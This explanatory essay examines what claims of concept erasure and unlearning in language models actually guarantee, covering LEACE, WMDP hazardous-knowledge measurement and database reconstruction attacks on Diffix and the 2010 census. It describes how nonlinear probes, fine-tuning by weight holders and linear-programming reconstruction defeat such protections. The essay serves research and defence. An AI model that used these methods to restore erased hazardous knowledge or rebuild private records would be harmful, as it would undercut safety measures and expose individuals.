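# What database reconstruction attacks imply for claims that a concept was erased

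## What it means to say that a concept was erased

Concept erasure methods edit the numbers inside a neural network so that a chosen property of the input, such as a person's gender, no longer shows in them. Engineers use these methods to keep gender or race out of automated decisions, to find out which properties a network relies on, and to remove private details from data before sharing it. Researchers hope to do something similar with dangerous knowledge in language models, for example about pathogens. A typical report of success is "we erased gender from these embeddings, and a probe is at chance," but this result rules out less than it seems to.

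An experiment in *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the claim. The researchers took a public collection of short biographies, each labelled with the person's profession and gender, and fed them to BERT, an early language model. For each biography, BERT's last layer produces a list of 768 numbers. This list is a representation, the form in which a network encodes an input at some layer. People tend to call it an embedding once they store it or pass it on. The concept is the property the researchers want to remove, here gender, which is recorded for each input as a label Z, male or female. A probe is a classifier trained to predict Z from the representations alone. The experiment used logistic regression as its probe, which multiplies each number by a fixed coefficient, adds the results and turns the sum into a probability.

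Gender is easy to predict from unedited BERT embeddings. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) did so with 99.4% accuracy using a small neural network, compared with 53.5% for a guess that ignores the embedding. After Belrose and colleagues applied least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), logistic regression predicted gender no better than guessing. The embeddings remained useful for predicting profession, as another classifier chose the correct one from 28 options 77.3% of the time, down from 79.3% before the edit.

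So a logistic regression will not recover gender from these embeddings. This is useful, but a probe at chance sometimes shows even less. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a linear probe scores at chance by construction on the data used to fit the edit, so its failure there is no evidence about new data. Testing a probe on held-out data does provide evidence, but only about whether that particular probe can recover the concept.

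A reader of the claim may have something stricter in mind: that the embeddings contain no information about gender. Mutual information makes this exact. Write H(Z) for the uncertainty about Z before anyone looks at the representation X, and H(Z|X) for the uncertainty left afterwards, both in bits. Then

I(X;Z) = H(Z) − H(Z|X).

In the biographies, H(Z) is about 0.996 bits because the two genders are nearly balanced. The mutual information equals H(Z) if the embedding determines the gender, and zero if the embedding gives no information about it. Unlike the probe, the definition puts no limit on how much computing the observer does. Suppose the embeddings had only two coordinates, with the men's points spread evenly around a small circle and the women's around a larger circle with the same centre. Both groups have the same average point, so a fully trained logistic regression gives everybody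 the same score. But an observer who measures the distance from the centre gets the gender right every time.

Zero mutual information can also be too strict a standard. Belrose and colleagues note that a representation could hold the concept in encrypted form, so that the information is present but no feasible computation can extract it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026), however, makes zero mutual information a condition for guarding against every predictor. The paper criticizes earlier nonlinear methods for leaving it unclear whether an attribute has been removed or has only become harder to recover.

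### Embeddings, activations and weights

Researchers use "erasure" for editing stored embeddings, as in the biography experiment, and for two other operations. To tell these operations apart, we need to distinguish representations from weights. A network's weights are the numbers it learns in training and applies to every input, while a representation is what those weights produce for one particular input. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the network further on new data.

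Data sharing is the main reason to edit embeddings before release. In the case that He and colleagues study, a hospital sends outside teams embeddings of chest X-rays, instead of the images, so that they can build a detector for collapsed lungs. Without an edit, the embeddings also show whether a patient has a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment that the teams have no permission to learn about. The hospital fits an edit once, on its own labelled data, and applies it to every embedding before release. A claim of erasure here concerns the released file and what people can predict from it, not the model that made the file. That model is public, so anyone who gets hold of an original X-ray can compute an unedited embedding.

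The same kind of edit can also run inside a working model. Belrose and colleagues apply LEACE at every layer to the model's activations, the representations it computes on the way to its output, and call this procedure concept scrubbing. They fit the edits from the first layer to the last, because an edit at one layer changes what arrives at all the later ones. When they scrubbed parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its prediction error on ordinary text rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 0.69. That is decent evidence that the model relies on parts of speech. Scrubbing supports claims of this sort, about what a model uses and how it behaves while the edit is running. It doesn't change the weights, so the concept returns when the edit is switched off.

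Changing the weights is the most ambitious operation because it comes with the claim that the model itself no longer has something. Researchers call this unlearning, but they disagree about what the term means. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that it should be reserved for the deletion of data. Given a training set D and a precisely listed forget set F within it, unlearning succeeds if the edited model is indistinguishable, or nearly so, from one retrained on D without F. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call this "untraining". For them, unlearning must produce a model that matches one that never saw any example of the unwanted behaviour, including those not listed in F.

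The two definitions can give very different results. If F holds ten articles about a virus and D holds a thousand more, a model retrained without the ten will still answer questions about the virus. Untraining has succeeded, but the model still has the knowledge. Claims that hazardous knowledge was erased therefore need to use the wider definition.

Much of what researchers call unlearning meets neither definition. Yoon and colleagues sort these methods by purpose. Some lower the probability of certain answers, and some scramble the activations on certain topics. Others overwrite one fact with another, or train the model to reply that it does not know. Any of these can support a claim that the model does not give a particular answer to particular prompts. A developer needs further evidence to claim that the knowledge is no longer in the weights.

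### Five attackers

Knowing what an edit changed is not enough to know which attackers it stops. Triantafillou and colleagues observe that methods that work on representations may guarantee erasure only against a chosen class of predictors. Security researchers address this by describing the attacker in a threat model. In the hospital case, the attacker might be one of the participating clinics. It knows from its own records which of its patients had a chest tube, so without seeing the edit, it can train a predictor on their released embeddings and apply it to everyone else's.

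Five attackers cover the claims that people make about erasure.

| Attacker | What they see | What they can compute | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear reader | Edited representations, with Z known for some of them | Weighted sums of the coordinates | Predicting Z for the rest better than a constant guess |
| Nonlinear reader | Edited representations, with Z known for some of them | Any predictor, including neural networks | Predicting Z for the rest better than a constant guess |
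| Informed reader | Edited representations plus side information, meaning anything known from outside the release | Any predictor | Predicting Z better than the side information alone allows |
| Query-only user | A model's answers to prompts, sometimes with the probabilities behind them | Any series of prompts, including an automated search for ones that work | Getting the knowledge out in usable form |
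| Weight holder | The weights, and so every activation on any input | Probing, editing and fine-tuning | Restoring the knowledge for much less effort than teaching it from scratch |

When someone who holds the weights recovers a concept, the result has to be compared with teaching that concept to a model that never learned it. Anyone can fine-tune a model on textbooks until it learns their contents, so recovery alone doesn't show that the model already had the knowledge. Recovery counts against the erasure when it takes too little training for the model to have learned the concept anew. Developers who publish their weights should expect someone to attempt this, or to do it by accident. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026), a paper on image generators, starts from the fact that a provider can't control fine-tuning after release, and that even fine-tuning without hostile intent may undo the erasure.

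The biography claim holds against the linear reader in the table, at least on the data that Belrose and colleagues used to fit the edit. It does not hold against the nonlinear reader, because a nonlinear probe can readily recover an attribute after linear erasure, according to Simai and colleagues. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* about every linear method they review, including LEACE.

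Even zero mutual information between the release and the concept would not be enough to stop a reader with outside knowledge from inferring the concept. He and colleagues give an example in which Z and W are independent flips of a fair coin, and the release reveals only whether they match. The release alone carries no information about Z, but a reader who knows W can use it to work out Z.

The query-only user and the weight holder are irrelevant to the biography claim because nobody changed BERT's weights. The same sentence is therefore correct, wrong or irrelevant depending on the attacker, so an erasure claim is incomplete unless it specifies one.

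### The comparison with databases

Privacy researchers faced a similar problem with databases. A statistics office wants to publish totals about a population without exposing individuals. Blocking queries that looked dangerous was not enough, because attackers could combine many harmless-looking totals to rebuild individual records (a reconstruction attack) or match a release against other data to identify people (a linkage attack). Researchers moved towards guarantees that do not depend on predicting the attack, mainly differential privacy, under which a release barely changes when one person's record does.

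The parts of the two problems line up roughly as follows.

| Database | Erased representation or model |
|---|---|
| Secret record: one person's entry | Concept: the label Z, or the knowledge that should be gone |
| Published statistic: a total or an average | Readout: a coordinate of an embedding, or an answer to a prompt |
| Analyst who combines the statistics | Probe that combines the coordinates |
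| Outside records, such as an electoral roll | Side information, such as a known diagnosis |

For shared embeddings, the match with database privacy is close, because whether a given patient had a chest tube is one person's secret, just as it would be in a table of hospital records. For dangerous knowledge the match is only partial, mainly because privacy protects facts about individuals, while hazardous knowledge is general. A fact about how viruses spread may appear in thousands of documents, so protecting any one of them does not hide it. Triantafillou and colleagues illustrate this with a model trained under differential privacy. Such a model has memorised hardly anything from any single example, so untraining one example takes no work. But the model may still have learned the example's subject very well, and unlearning that subject would require a substantial change.

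### Hazardous knowledge and how WMDP measures it

Hazardous knowledge is knowledge that would help someone cause mass harm, for instance with biological, chemical or cyber weapons. Measuring it in public is awkward, because a thorough exam on building weapons would be useful to the people it is meant to stop. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) therefore uses a proxy, as its full name, Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, indicates. Its questions cover material related to the dangerous knowledge. Some cover precursors, such as research that comes before the creation of a new pathogen. Others cover neighbouring topics close to the boundary of what is sensitive, or single components of a larger attack, such as one part of a cyberweapon.

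Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions in *The WMDP Benchmark* from threat models. In biology these run from the idea for an attack through design, building and testing, in cybersecurity from scouting a target to keeping control of it, and in chemistry from buying materials to deployment. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question, and the team removed any that reviewers flagged as sensitive. The set cost more than $200,000 to develop. The published version has 3,668 questions, which *ICCU* (2026), a later unlearning paper that uses the benchmark, breaks down into 1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry.

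Every question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25%. The scoring program takes the letter to which the model assigns the highest probability, out of A, B, C and D, as its answer, so a model cannot lower its score just by refusing to reply. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge that a malicious user would need, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan.

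An early version of the paper, with a somewhat larger question set, gives an example of success on this measure. An unlearning method called CUT lowered the score of Zephyr-7B, a small open model, from 65.5% to 29.3% on the biology questions and from 42.9% to 24.9% on cybersecurity. On MMLU, a general exam in 57 subjects, the model's score fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%, but it fell a great deal on the virology and computer security sections, which contain introductory material. General facts are hard to remove selectively because the hazardous ones are closely related to the ones that students and defenders need. Li and colleagues did not try to unlearn chemistry because they were unsure that the safety gain would outweigh the loss of general ability.

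Their one direct check of the proxy was to test the models privately on 122 biology questions that they had removed during writing as too sensitive to publish. Accuracy on these questions was similar to accuracy on the public ones, both before and after unlearning. So the public biology questions do seem to track more dangerous knowledge when it is tested in the same multiple-choice format.

It is less certain that a low score means the knowledge is missing. Yoon and colleagues classify WMDP as a measure of capability suppression, since it involves no defined set of training data to delete and no retrained model to compare with. Its multiple-choice test covers only a user who can do nothing but query the model, and only one fixed way of asking. Li and colleagues also trained linear probes on every layer of the unlearned models, and these scored only slightly above chance. Those results don't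 show what a nonlinear probe would find, or what someone with the weights could recover with a little fine-tuning.

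## Reading the guarantee that linear erasure gives

The claim that a linear probe cannot detect gender in the edited biographies rests on both a theorem and an experiment. The theorem's conditions determine how much erasure can guarantee.

A linear predictor is a weighted sum of a representation's coordinates plus a constant. To score it, researchers choose a loss, a number that grows as a prediction gets worse, and average it over the data. The theorem applies to convex losses, for which the loss at the average of several predictions is never higher than the average of their separate losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimises, are both convex. The baseline is the best constant predictor, which gives everyone the same answer whatever their representation. For the biographies, the best constant predictor under cross-entropy gives every person a 53.5%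 chance of belonging to the more common gender.

A representation X linearly guards a concept Z if no linear predictor has a lower expected loss than the best constant, under any convex loss. Belrose and colleagues prove in *LEACE* that this is equivalent to each of two conditions that are much easier to check:

- every class has the same mean representation, E[X | Z = i] = E[X];
- every coordinate of X has zero covariance with the label, Cov(X, Z) = 0.

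For a concept with two values, these two conditions are equivalent. If a fraction p of the inputs has the concept, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the class means, so it is zero exactly when the means are equal. An engineer can therefore check linear guardedness, which covers infinitely many predictors, by computing the two class means and subtracting one from the other.

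### Why equal means defeat a linear probe

The proof that equal means are enough uses Jensen's inequality, the general form of the convexity rule above. For any linear predictor of gender, Jensen's inequality implies that replacing each man's prediction with the average prediction for men cannot increase the men's average loss. Because the predictor is linear, that average is also its prediction for the men's average embedding. Both steps also hold for women. If men and women have the same average embedding, everyone therefore ends up with the same prediction. The original predictor did no better than this constant prediction, and so no better than the best constant prediction.

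Logistic regression is enough to show that equal means are also necessary. At the best constant predictor, where every weight is zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to one coordinate's weight is minus the covariance between that coordinate and the label. If the covariance is not zero, a small change to the weight in the right direction lowers the loss, so a linear predictor beats the best constant. Any difference between the class means, however small, therefore gives logistic regression some advantage, provided there is enough training data.

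### From repeated projections to one formula

Earlier methods found the directions to remove by trial. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, removes the direction the classifier relied on from the data, and repeats with a new classifier until no linear classifier succeeds. Ravfogel and colleagues tested it on GloVe, an older kind of embedding that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating the most male-associated words from the most female-associated ones fell from 100% to 49.3% after 35 rounds. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, which they expected because they had targeted only linear classifiers.

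INLP can remove a lot of unrelated information. When Belrose and colleagues used it to remove 18 part-of-speech tags from a layer of BERT, 20 rounds deleted 360 of the 768 dimensions, and a linear classifier still did better than always guessing the most common tag. On the same task, LEACE deleted 17 dimensions. R-LACE, a method from 2022, replaced INLP's rounds with gradual optimisation of an eraser against a linear classifier. It came close to perfect erasure on the biographies, but LEACE was about a hundred times faster.

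*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) also suggested that a single step might be enough. It compared 35 rounds of INLP with one projection that removes the direction between the two class means, and found similar protection against linear classifiers. The theorem explains this result, since the projection makes the two means equal.

Many edits make the means equal, including the useless one that sets every coordinate to zero. LEACE is the affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) that does so with the smallest mean squared change to the data. Its formula is

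r(x) = x − W⁺ P W (x − E[X]).

Reading the formula from right to left gives the steps:

1. Subtract the mean and whiten the data, meaning multiply by a matrix W that makes the coordinates uncorrelated and gives each of them variance one.
2. Apply P, which keeps only the part of the whitened data lying along directions that correlate with Z. For a concept with two values there is just one such direction.
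3. Undo the whitening with W⁺, and subtract the result from the original x.

Whitening lets the edit keep more of the useful content. Belrose and colleagues give an example with two coordinates, in which the concept is a random sign, +1 or −1. The first coordinate is another random sign, unrelated to the concept, and the second is the sum of the first coordinate and the concept. The obvious edit sets the second coordinate to zero, for a mean squared change of 2. LEACE replaces the second coordinate with a copy of the first, for a mean squared change of 1. This removes the concept just as completely but keeps the part of the second coordinate that was unrelated to it.

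### An example in which the whole concept survives

A small example shows how much an edit can leave behind while satisfying the theorem in full. Let z and s be independent fair signs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The concept is z, and the representation has three coordinates:

X = (z, s, zs).

The three coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance one, so whitening changes nothing. The mean of X is (1, 0, 0) when z = +1 and (−1, 0, 0) when z = −1. The two means differ only in the first coordinate, so LEACE sets that coordinate to zero and leaves the others unchanged.

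| z | s | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | (+1, +1, +1) | (0, +1, +1) |
| +1 | −1 | (+1, −1, −1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| −1 | +1 | (−1, +1, −1) | (0, +1, −1) |
| −1 | −1 | (−1, −1, +1) | (0, −1, +1) |

After the edit, both classes have mean (0, 0, 0), and a logistic regression trained on these points gives each one a probability of 50%. But multiplying the two remaining coordinates recovers the concept without error, because s² = 1 and so s × zs = z. The representation still carries one bit of information about z, as it did before the edit.

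Someone who knows to multiply s by zs can recover z as well after the erasure as before. Inspecting the coordinates one at a time would not reveal z, because s and zs are each independent of it.

The theorem is about convex losses, and accuracy is not one of them, so a linear rule can still beat chance on the edited data. In the example, predicting z = +1 whenever s + zs is greater than 1, and z = −1 otherwise, gets three of the four rows right, for an accuracy of 75%. Training a logistic regression will not find this rule, because the rule has a higher cross-entropy than a constant prediction, but a search for the most accurate cutoff would. *Null It Out* defines data as linearly guarded when no linear classifier has better accuracy than the majority guess, and by that definition the edited data are not guarded. So "every linear probe is at chance" is correct for probes fitted by minimising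 a convex loss, which covers ordinary practice, but not for every possible linear classifier.

### Gender in biographies and grammar in language models

*LEACE* first tested whether removing gender also makes a profession classifier fairer. For each profession, *LEACE* compared the proportion of women whom the classifier labelled correctly with the same proportion for men. The typical gap (the root mean square over all 28 professions) fell from 0.198 to 0.084, with the small loss of accuracy already described. The classifier's errors also followed gender stereotypes less closely, as the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

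Those results are for a classifier that was not retrained. When the researchers refitted it to the edited embeddings, accuracy recovered from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap rose from 0.084 to 0.158, which undid about two thirds of the earlier reduction. This is consistent with the theorem, because linear guardedness makes the average scores of men and women equal over the whole dataset, whereas the gap compares men and women within a profession. Ravfogel and colleagues had already warned that a classifier could still recover gender among the nurses in a dataset that was guarded for gender as a whole. If the edited embeddings are given to people who train their own classifiers, the gap is therefore likely to be closer to 0.158 than to 0.084.

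The other experiments used erasure to find out what language models rely on. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time and measured how well the model still filled in missing words. With LEACE, performance barely changed until layer 8 and fell most at layer 11, whereas INLP had its greatest effect at layer 6. A researcher would therefore draw different conclusions about where BERT uses grammar depending on the method. The LEACE result is easier to trust, because INLP had deleted hundreds of dimensions and much of the damage may have had nothing to do with parts of speech.

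If only one layer is edited, a later layer could rebuild the concept. This would be easy in the three-coordinate example, where the sum s + zs is 2 or −2 when z = +1, and 0 when z = −1, so its absolute value minus one is exactly z. Two ordinary neurons can compute an absolute value, after which any linear reader can recover z. Concept scrubbing addresses this by applying LEACE at the input to every layer.

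The researchers scrubbed seven models, fitting the edits on about four million tokens (words or pieces of words) and measuring prediction error on another four million. An automatic tagger supplied the part-of-speech labels. The table gives the error for four of the models, in bits per byte of text. "SAL" is an earlier one-step eraser that makes the class means equal but does not minimise the change to the data. The last column gives the error of a predictor that uses only how common each token is.

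| Model | No edit | Random directions removed | LEACE | SAL | Token frequency only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 3.44 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

The other models show the same pattern as LLaMA 7B, but it is harder to say how heavily they all depend on parts of speech. The figures for SAL are much higher than those for LEACE even though both methods remove the same concept, and Belrose and colleagues attribute the difference to collateral damage. The LEACE figures may include some too. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicts text worse than token frequencies alone would, but a model that had lost only its grammar could presumably still use those frequencies.

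Scrubbing also needed a fix because LEACE can increase the norm of representations, and in early runs the norm grew at certain layers until the model's output became NaN. Blending the LEACE matrix with the SAL matrix just enough to stop the growth solved this. The representations remain linearly guarded because any blend of two matrices that each remove the covariance with Z also removes it.

A scrubbed model may still be able to use the concept. Each layer is nonlinear, so it could use parts of speech in the way that multiplication uses the two surviving coordinates. Belrose and colleagues also worry that a model scrubbed during training might learn to encode the concept in a completely nonlinear form. They call for tests on concepts much narrower than parts of speech.

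### The guarantee on new data

LEACE can only equalise averages measured on the data used to fit it, so its guarantee is exact only for those data. After erasure, the best logistic regression on them predicts a constant, so a probe that scores at chance there confirms only that the code works.

On new data the averages differ slightly, because the eraser removed an estimate of the direction between the class means rather than the true one. He and colleagues work out roughly how much remains. Suppose the representation has d dimensions and the engineer fits the eraser on n examples, of which a fraction p has the concept. In whitened coordinates, the squared distance that remains between the true class means is about

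(d − 1) / (n p(1 − p)).

If the original signal was strong compared with the estimation error, the formula depends on the number of dimensions relative to the number of examples and on how rare the concept is, but not on the strength of the signal.

Converting the distance into an AUROC shows what it means for an attacker. AUROC is the probability that a score ranks a random person who has the concept above a random person who does not, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For 768 dimensions and 10,000 examples split evenly between the classes, the formula implies that a linear score can reach about 0.65 on new data. With a million examples, the figure falls to about 0.52. For the chest X-rays, He et al. fitted their eraser on roughly 11,000 images, of which about 7% showed a chest tube, and the formula gives about 0.76.

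These figures assume bell-shaped classes and an attacker who already knows which direction the eraser missed. A real attacker has to estimate that direction from data, so He and colleagues treat the formula only as a rough upper reference. They measured a smaller leak on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs labelled with attributes such as eyeglasses. Linear probes scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and averaged between 0.538 and 0.554 on people the eraser had not seen. This small leak may still matter when the attribute is sensitive and the release is large.

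An engineer who has labels for the whole release can avoid this problem by fitting the eraser on the exact embeddings to be released, which makes the class means equal in the released file. This does not help with embeddings that arrive after the fit, such as those from a hospital that keeps taking X-rays.

More data will not help if the new data come from a different source. Ravfogel and colleagues note that their method assumes training and test data from the same distribution, which they call hard to achieve in practice. LEACE relies on the same assumption because an eraser fitted on one hospital's patients equalises the averages for those patients, not for patients at another hospital.

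The guarantee also requires the network that produces the embeddings to stay the same. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) deals with an encoder that is still in training, which can move private information into directions that a fixed eraser does not touch. The paper's remedy is to refit the eraser every five passes through the training data.

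Even when the means are exactly equal, the theorem covers only linear predictors applied directly to the representation. A second classifier trained on the outputs of a multiclass probe can sometimes recover what the edit removed. The theorem also does not cover nonlinear predictors. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that erasing a concept against nonlinear predictors without ruining the representation is intractable unless one knows in detail how the data were generated.

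### When the eraser uses the true labels

Ordinary LEACE needs labels only while an engineer fits it, and then applies the same formula to every input. A variant, oracle LEACE, uses the true label of each input it edits. For a concept with two equally common values, oracle LEACE shifts every member of each class by half the difference between the two class means, so that the means become equal. This changes the data even less than ordinary LEACE, but it can make the concept easier to recover.

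Oracle LEACE can increase the information that data contain about a concept, even with a single coordinate. In one example, women and men are equally common. Women's values are 0 or 1 with equal probability, while men's are 0 a quarter of the time and 1 three quarters of the time. The averages are 0.5 and 0.75, and the best possible guess of gender from the value is right 62.5% of the time. Oracle LEACE adds 0.125 to each woman's value and subtracts 0.125 from each man's, so that both averages become 0.625. The women's values are then 0.125 and 1.125, and the men's are −0.125 and 0.875. No value occurs in both groups, so anyone who knows the four values can identify every person's gender. The edit has increased the information about gender from about 0.05 bits to a full bit. Ordinary LEACE would have set every value to 0.625, leaving no information about gender.

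EleutherAI, where LEACE originated, warned about this when it published the oracle variant. In its preliminary experiments, networks trained from scratch on the edited data often became better at extracting the concept than networks trained on the original data. Ordinary LEACE does not have this risk, because an edit that does not use the label cannot add information about it.

Quirke and Belrose (2025), in *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features*, give more detailed evidence from QLEACE, a related eraser that uses labels to give every class the same spread as well as the same mean. They trained image classifiers on the edited pictures and measured how hard the classes were to learn, with a score that adds up the errors a network makes as its training set grows. For ConvNeXt V2, a modern image network, the score was 5.09 on the original pictures and 5.20 after ordinary LEACE. After QLEACE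 it was 1.67, so the erasure had made the classes far easier to learn. Simpler networks mostly learned less easily from the QLEACE pictures than from the originals, but they could sometimes use the extra information. On CIFARNet, another collection of pictures, even plain networks with two or three layers ended up with lower errors after QLEACE than on the unedited data.

The same thing can happen with medical data. *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings* (2023) reports that an eraser for chest X-ray embeddings reduced the AUROC for predicting a patient's sex from 0.979 to 0.507. He and colleagues later tested this kind of orthogonalization on the chest-tube problem. The method subtracts the part of an embedding that a linear regression can predict from the patient's true label, as oracle LEACE does, apart from a constant shift. A hospital that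 used it to hide its patients' treatment would have made that treatment easier to detect. Among patients with the same diagnosis, a neural network's AUROC for detecting chest tubes rose from 0.877 with the unedited embeddings to 0.944 with the edited ones, and from 0.803 to 0.946 with embeddings from another medical model.

### What to ask for

Anyone who reports that "we erased gender from these embeddings, and a probe is at chance" should first say which data the probe saw. The useful test is to train a new linear probe on edited embeddings and score it on people whose data was not used to fit the eraser or the probe. The report should give the result with its margin of error, the number of dimensions, and the number of fitting examples in each class, so that readers can judge whether a small leak is expected from the sample size. It should also name the version of the network that produced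 the embeddings and the population the examples came from.

If the eraser used the true label of each input it edited, a linear probe at chance is no reassurance, and the report should compare a strong nonlinear probe's performance before and after the edit. If the edit runs inside a working model, the report needs a control that removes the same number of random directions. If other people will train on the edited embeddings, any claim about fairness should be based on results from classifiers refitted to those embeddings.

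A report could include all of this and still describe the three-coordinate example, where a fitted linear probe would stay near chance with any number of new samples, but one multiplication recovers the concept. So the claim should include the word "linear" unless there is separate evidence about nonlinear readers.

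## How private records were rebuilt from published totals

In the three-coordinate example, neither of the remaining coordinates revealed the concept, but their product did. Published totals can behave in much the same way. Suppose four people each have a secret bit, which is 1 if they have some illness and 0 if they do not, and a hospital publishes three counts:

- x₁ + x₂ = 1
- x₁ + x₃ = 2
- x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ = 3

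The second count means that persons 1 and 3 are both ill. The first count then means that person 2 is healthy, and the total means that person 4 is ill.

A careful hospital would withhold a count of two out of two, because that count alone reveals that both people are ill. But suppose it publishes x₁ + x₂ = 1, x₂ + x₃ = 1, x₂ + x₄ = 1 and the same total of 3. No pair count alone shows which of the two people is ill. If person 2 were ill, the other three would be healthy and the total would be 1. The published total is 3, so person 2 is healthy and the other three are ill, as before.

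The obvious defense is to add a little noise to the counts. Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim worked out in *Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (2003) how much noise an attacker can overcome.

### How much noise stops the attack

In this model, each of n people has one secret bit. The attacker knows enough other facts about them to tell them apart, and asks how many people who fit some description have a bit of 1. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) stresses that the questions never name an individual. The system answers each question with an error of at most α people.

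Suppose first that the attacker gets an answer for every possible group. The attacker then writes down any list of n bits whose counts are all within α of the published ones. At least one such list exists, because the true one qualifies. Dinur and Nissim proved that any such list is wrong about at most 4α people.

To prove this, let S be the group of ill people whom the list marks as healthy. The true count for S is the size of S, and the list's count for S is zero. The published count for S is within α of both, so S has at most 2α members. The same argument applies to the healthy people whom the list marks as ill, so the list is wrong about at most 4α people in total. The attacker doesn't need to know who is in S, because the published counts cover every group and so rule out any list for which S has more than 2α members.

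With 1,000 people and counts that are off by up to 50, the attacker therefore gets at least 800 people right. But 1,000 people form 2¹⁰⁰⁰ groups, far too many to ask about.

A second result makes the attack practical. The attacker asks about roughly n random groups, up to logarithmic factors, and treats each answer as a constraint on the unknown bits. Checking every list of zeros and ones would take too long, so the attacker lets each unknown be any number between 0 and 1. A linear program, a standard and fast optimisation method, finds values that satisfy all the constraints, and the attacker rounds each one to 0 or 1.

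This works because a candidate that is wrong about m people has counts that differ from the true ones by at least about √m on some of the random groups. A candidate that fits the answers can differ from the truth by no more than 2α, so m is at most a constant times α². For 10,000 people and counts that are off by up to 10, at most a constant times 100 records are wrong. The attack recovers almost everybody only if the error in the counts is well below √n, which is 100 here.

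An office could introduce errors of about √n by discarding a random half of the records and doubling the counts from the other half. No attacker could then recover the discarded records. But the office may still reveal everything about the people whose records it kept, so noise that defeats reconstruction is not necessarily enough to protect privacy.

The theorem also depends on the kind of questions asked. Cohen and colleagues note that counts for combinations of attributes, such as people with blue eyes, brown hair and a birthday in August, are varied enough for reconstruction. Histograms are not varied enough, and an office can protect them with much less noise. An efficient attack still exists even if only three quarters of the answers have small errors.

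### Diffix and its patches

Diffix, a commercial system from the startup Aircloak, answered questions about private databases and was designed to block this attack with less noise. *Reconstruction Attacks in Practice* (2020), by the same four researchers, describes how Diffix performed against it.

Aircloak designed Diffix by finding known attacks and building a defence against each. An attacker might count the clients with a certain loan status, ask again with one client left out, and subtract, so Diffix added noise to its answers. The attacker might then average out the noise by repeating the questions, so Diffix gave repeated questions the same noise. To block the Dinur–Nissim attack, it also added a separate piece of noise for each condition in a question. Picking out 500 random clients by number takes 500 conditions, which makes the combined noise about √500, or 22, times the noise for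 one condition.

Aloni Cohen and Kobbi Nissim needed to select random groups of clients using very few conditions, and they found a way during a prize competition that Aircloak ran in 2017 and 2018. They multiplied each client's identification number by a constant, raised the result to a fractional power, and asked about the clients for whom a chosen decimal digit was below 5. This single condition selects about half the clients, more or less at random, and changing the power or the digit gives a new group. They ran a linear program on the answers for 455 records and recovered every loan status correctly.

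Aircloak responded by banning arithmetic on columns that identify people. In 2020 Travis Dick, Matthew Joseph and Zachary Schutzman attacked a database of taxi rides. They used each ride's pickup latitude, which Diffix did not treat as identifying because many rides had a recorded latitude of zero. But within a group of about 450 rides chosen by distance, every latitude was different, and its last four digits were practically random. They recovered whether each passenger had paid by cash or card with over 95% accuracy. By attacking one digit at a time, they also recovered about 90% of social security numbers in full.

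Aircloak then banned the combination of arithmetic and rounding that both attacks relied on. This stopped them, but an attacker may find other ways to select random-looking groups. Aircloak deserves credit for paying people to look for these weaknesses. Even so, after each patch it could only say that the attacks it knew about no longer worked.

### Rebuilding the 2010 US census

The US Census Bureau tried the attack on its own data. In 2010 it had protected its published tables by swapping some households between locations and by releasing only counts. Many of these counts were for single census blocks, which are the smallest areas and sometimes have only one resident. The Bureau had far stricter rules for individual records because it reasoned that counts reveal less than records do. It released only a 10% sample of the records and gave no location more precise than an area of 100,000 people.

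Abowd, Adams and colleagues tested this assumption in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023; final version 2025). They tried to rebuild the census block, sex, age, race and Hispanic status of each of 308.7 million people from 34 sets of tables, which contained about 5 billion of the more than 150 billion published statistics.

Some blocks are simple enough to reconstruct by hand. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident. One table shows that this person was white, another that he was a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he was not Hispanic. Combining the tables gives his full description. For larger blocks, the researchers turned the counts into equations and solved them with commercial optimisation software. In a block of 16 people in Jefferson County, Alabama, only one set of records fits all the tables.

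The researchers could check whether a reconstruction was unique without any confidential data. After finding one, they used software to calculate how much another could differ and still match every table. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one reconstruction was possible. Across the country, at most 20.1% of the rebuilt records could be wrong. When the researchers left out two tables about race, the number of people in blocks with only one possible reconstruction fell to 82.9 million, so publishing those two tables had exposed another 14.3 million people.

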